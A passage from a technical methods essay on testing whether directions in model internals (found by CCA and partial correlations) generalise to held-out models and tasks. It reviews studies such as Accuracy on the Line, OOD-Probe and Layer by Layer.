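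To find out which directions carry over to C, the researcher has to leave C out of the fit and test the directions on it afterwards. Adding C to the fit would not reveal this. If C correlates 0.5 with both A and B, the canonical correlations become 0.561 and 0.447, almost the same as before, and the second pair gives C a weight of zero.

The result also depends on which task is held out. A near-copy of task A would correlate about 0.2 with feature 2, so the contrast would seem to generalise. Tasks that share a source, format or skill should therefore be kept together when tasks are held out, just as related models are.

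### Holding out tasks and models together

A test of generalisation to new models and new tasks needs to hold out both at once. It takes six steps:

1. Sort the tasks into families and the models into families.
2. Set aside one family of tasks and one group of model families. This divides the table of scores into four blocks.
3. Fit everything on the remaining models and tasks, including the preprocessing and the signs of the pairs.
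4. Compute the internal-side variate for the held-out models, using the weights $a$ and the feature means $\bar x$ from the fit:
$$u_{\text{new}} = (X_{\text{new}} - \bar x)\,a.$$
5. Correlate $u_{\text{new}}$ with the held-out models' scores on each held-out task, and average over the tasks in the family.
6. Repeat with other families of tasks and groups of models.

Step 5 uses only the internal side because the fit provides no score-side weights for held-out tasks. The researcher should not fit new score weights to those tasks, since that would again mean choosing weights to maximise the correlation. The researcher should also compute correlations across models for one task at a time, because pooling all combinations of model and task lets differences in task difficulty affect the result.

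The table compares this test with simpler ones. The first two columns of numbers come from the three-task example. The last column comes from a different case, in which a researcher with 40 models uses ten pure-noise features to predict a score that correlates 0.6 with the score on the held-out task.

| Held out | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Ten noise features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
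| Models only | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tasks only | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Models and tasks | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Holding out only models removes the noise, but the contrast between A and B still looks as strong as before. Holding out only tasks shows that this contrast is task-specific, but some of the noise remains because the noise features have fitted the peculiarities of these 40 models, and a model that does unexpectedly well on one task tends to do well on others. Only holding out both models and tasks gives the right result in all three columns.

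The joint test uses data less efficiently than the others, and the number of task families limits what it can show. Eight tasks in three families provide only three results about new families, however many models there are. A permutation test over models can show that the average correlation for those three families is above zero, but not that a fourth family would behave the same way.

### Directions that only track general ability

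A direction that mainly tracks model size can also pass the joint test, because larger models tend to do better on new tasks. Suppose a feature correlates 0.8 with the logarithm of parameter count, which in turn correlates 0.6 with the score on every task. If the feature is related to the scores only through parameter count, it will correlate 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) with the score on each new task.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of how much language-model scores have in common. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, so a plain average of the standardised scores accounts for about 58 per cent of their variance.

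Burnell and colleagues then used factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many scores by a few hidden variables. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and they interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. All three rose with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51 respectively. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). The scores therefore had a large shared component, but also a contrast between abilities that a single average would hide.

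Burnell and colleagues caution that the sample was small, the model fit was somewhat poor and the factors depend on the tasks included. A Bayesian version of the analysis gave much the same three groups, but the reasoning factor looks particularly fragile. Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for almost four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may largely describe how they differ from the other 27 models.

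In a model-level CCA, a researcher could replace dozens of task columns with three columns of factor scores, which would lower the correlation expected by chance. The researcher would have to estimate the factors without using the held-out models and tasks.

For image classifiers, in-distribution accuracy can account for almost all the differences in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, using the probit transformation to stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

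| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a different benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
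| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On several of these datasets, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line relating in-distribution to OOD accuracy, but not off it. With an $R^2$ of 0.997, in-distribution accuracy leaves only 0.3 per cent of the variance in OOD performance for internals to explain. A feature could therefore correlate strongly with OOD accuracy among such models and still add no predictive information beyond an ordinary test score.

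The pattern has exceptions. For tumour detection in tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 and 95 per cent on images from a new one. An $R^2$ also depends on the range of models compared. The bracket networks of Li and colleagues all had at least 99 per cent in-distribution accuracy, so it could not predict which rule they followed. Internals are most likely to add information in populations like these, where models perform equally well on familiar data but differently elsewhere.

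### Removing in-distribution performance

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlations to separate related attributes, and the same method can control for in-distribution accuracy when relating internals to scores. Suppose feature 1 correlates 0.35 with task C, and in-distribution accuracy correlates 0.5 with feature 1 and 0.7 with task C. Because 0.5 × 0.7 is 0.35, the partial correlation between feature 1 and task C is 0, and feature 1 predicts task C only through its correlation with in-distribution accuracy. If in-distribution accuracy correlated only 0.2 with feature 1, the partial correlation would be 0.30, and most of the relation would remain.

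*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* uses this method to test whether models that do better than expected on one OOD test set also do so on another. It covers four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters), three sizes of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM. Each model was trained with LoRA on MNLI or SNLI and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. The study leaves out neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

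The seven out-of-distribution test sets were WNLI, SciTail, RTE, HANS, ANLI, PAWS and whichever of MNLI and SNLI the model had not trained on. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general collection. HANS, ANLI and PAWS are adversarial. HANS tests whether a model relies on simple shortcuts, ANLI contains examples people wrote to fool models, and PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

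For every checkpoint, the study predicts accuracy on each OOD set from in-distribution accuracy, using a smooth curve. The residual $e_t^d$ is how much better checkpoint $t$ does on test set $d$ than the curve predicts. (Taori and colleagues had earlier called such residuals effective robustness.) The partial correlation between two test sets is then

$$\rho_{d_1,d_2}=\operatorname{corr}\left(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\right).$$

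The curve explained an average of 62 per cent of the variance in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, compared with 45 per cent for a straight line, which also left a visible trend in the residuals.

The study found no overall pattern by model family, model size or training set. The table shows two of the pairs it reports.

| Model | RTE and PAWS, trained on MNLI | RTE and PAWS, trained on SNLI | HANS and ANLI, trained on MNLI | HANS and ANLI, trained on SNLI |
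|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.28 | −0.64 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| OPT 13B | 0.52 | −0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| OPT 30B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| OLMo2 7B | −0.99 | −0.58 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2 13B | −0.93 | −0.12 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The partial correlation between RTE and PAWS changes sign from model to model, and for two sizes of OPT it also changes sign with the training set. The study concludes that a partial correlation is not a fixed property of two test sets, and that claims about generalisation need several test sets. HANS and ANLI are more consistent than this suggests, with a positive correlation in 15 of 16 cases. Shared skill may not be the reason, at least for OPT, whose accuracy on ANLI stayed within about three points of chance. A tendency to favour "Yes"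 or "No" on both test sets could produce the same correlation.

The final version of the paper reports that SmolLM, the newest model, had stronger partial correlations than OPT 2.7B. The published values, averaged over all 21 pairs of test sets, support this for MNLI (0.61 for SmolLM and 0.02 for OPT) but not for SNLI (0.12 for SmolLM and 0.14 for OPT).

The rows here are checkpoints from three training runs per setting, so even a correlation of −0.99 may come from two residuals that drifted in opposite directions over a few runs. The study also covers only one kind of task. It therefore does not show that residuals would be unrelated across independently trained models. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that a CCA direction fitted to the residuals from a few test sets will carry over to the next one.

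### When the adjustment removes too much

Whether a researcher should remove general ability depends on why it correlates with the internals, which correlations alone cannot show. If larger models have both more of some feature and higher scores, but the feature contributes nothing to those scores, size is a confounder and removing general ability is right. But the feature may itself improve general ability. For example, an attention pattern that helps a model track sentence structure would raise both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Regressing out in-distribution accuracy would then remove most of the feature's effect and make it look useless.

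Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy can also create a correlation. Suppose a general rule and a shortcut vary independently across models and contribute equally to in-distribution accuracy, but only the rule helps on OOD data. Reliance on the shortcut then has no correlation with OOD accuracy. Its partial correlation is −1, because among models with the same in-distribution accuracy, those that rely more on the shortcut rely less on the rule. This is useful for choosing between two models with equal in-distribution accuracy, but it does not mean that weakening the shortcut would raise OOD accuracy.

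Imperfect controls, by contrast, remove too little of the influence of ability. If ability correlates 0.7 with both a feature and a score and is the only link between them, their partial correlation controlling for ability should be 0. If one-fifth of the variance in the measure of ability is error, the partial correlation is 0.16. Parameter count is a rough measure of ability, and so is in-distribution accuracy once most models are close to 100 per cent.

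A study should report both the raw and the adjusted correlation. The raw correlation is useful for forecasting, while the adjusted one shows whether internals add anything to an ordinary test score. In the joint test, the adjustment can use the training models' results on the held-out tasks, which the fit ignores. The researcher can use these results to estimate the curve that predicts a held-out score from in-distribution accuracy, then apply it to the held-out models without having used their scores.

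### Relations that change sign

In-distribution accuracy does not always measure general ability well. In *Neural Coherence*, Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers on different mixtures of five datasets and compared their validation accuracy with their accuracy on target datasets. The correlation was positive for some targets, negative for others and absent for the rest. One likely reason is that each model's validation images came from its own mixture, and some mixtures are easier than others. When models differ in their training data, a researcher should measure ability on one common set of tasks before regressing it out.

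Within a single training run, accuracy on the source data and accuracy on the target data usually rise together at first, but target accuracy may later fall while source accuracy keeps rising. Guiroy and colleagues use each layer's activations to find the turning point. At each checkpoint, they compute simple statistics of these activations, such as the mean, for source images and for a few unlabelled target images. They then choose the checkpoint after which the two sets of statistics stop moving in the same direction.

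With five target images, this method worked well for a large network trained on ImageNet. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs, the chosen checkpoints averaged 43.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.7 for the checkpoint with the best source accuracy and 44.5 for the best available checkpoint. On EuroSAT satellite images, where the best source checkpoint was also the best for the target, the method lost only 0.3 points. The method needs some target images and assumes that target accuracy never peaks after source accuracy. A fixed canonical direction cannot adapt in this way because it uses no information about the target.

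The results in *OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) show a clearer reversal for an internal measurement. The researchers studied training algorithms meant to help image classifiers generalise to new sources of images. For each trained network, they fitted linear probes that predict an image's source from a layer's activations. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four datasets, they trained on three sources and tested on the fourth.

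Across algorithms, probe accuracy at the last three places measured correlated with accuracy on the left-out source at between 0.84 and 0.87, so networks that kept more information about the source seemed to generalise better. Within a single algorithm, however, the relation was mostly negative. For standard training, the three correlations were −0.81, −0.88 and −0.87, and at the final probe 17 of the 21 listed algorithms had a negative correlation.

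Both results have simpler explanations than a general effect of source information on generalisation. Four algorithms had accuracies between 0.44 and 0.53, while the others ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, so the positive correlation may mainly reflect the difference between training that failed and training that worked. The correlations within an algorithm appear to use only four points, one for each left-out source. If the left-out source is distinctive and easy to classify, accuracy on it will be high, and the three remaining sources will be harder for a probe to tell apart. That would produce a negative correlation even if source information had no effect on generalisation.

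A model-level CCA that pooled all these networks could find a positive or negative correlation, depending on how many algorithms and sources it included. Computing the correlation separately for each left-out source, with algorithms as rows, would prevent differences in difficulty between sources from affecting the comparison between algorithms.

### Comparing multi-task and single-task models

Another approach is to look for task-specific content inside a network without using scores. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on more than 60 language tasks at once, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each task alone. They then ran each task's inputs through the multi-task model and the matching single-task model, and computed the CKA between the two models' activations at every layer. They chose CKA over SVCCA because some tasks had few examples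 relative to the activations' 4,096 dimensions. They take high similarity to mean that the multi-task model holds the information the single-task model has learned.

They divided the 32 layers into three groups. In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was often less similar to the specialists than the original Llama 2 was, which they interpret as a sign of general features shared by all tasks. In layers 10 to 15, it became highly similar to all the specialists. The similarity stayed fairly high in layers 16 to 32, where they suggest the model refines its task-specific representations. Two further measurements fit this division. From layer 10 onwards, inputs from different kinds of task formed more distinct clusters than in the original model, and it took more principal components to cover 99 per cent of the variance in the activations.

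The division did not carry over fully to new tasks. On seven tasks that the multi-task model had not trained on, similarity to the specialists varied so much that Zhao and colleagues could not identify the middle group of layers. They tested only one base model, with LoRA. CKA also gives little weight to low-variance directions that may matter for a task. Low similarity in the early layers shows that the multi-task model differs from the specialists there, but testing whether those layers help on new tasks would give stronger evidence of shared generalisation.

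A researcher could test this with a model-level analysis. They would compute one set of features from the early layers of many models and another from the later layers, run the joint test on each, and see which set better predicts scores on held-out tasks. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the early-layer features should lose less of their correlation on new tasks.
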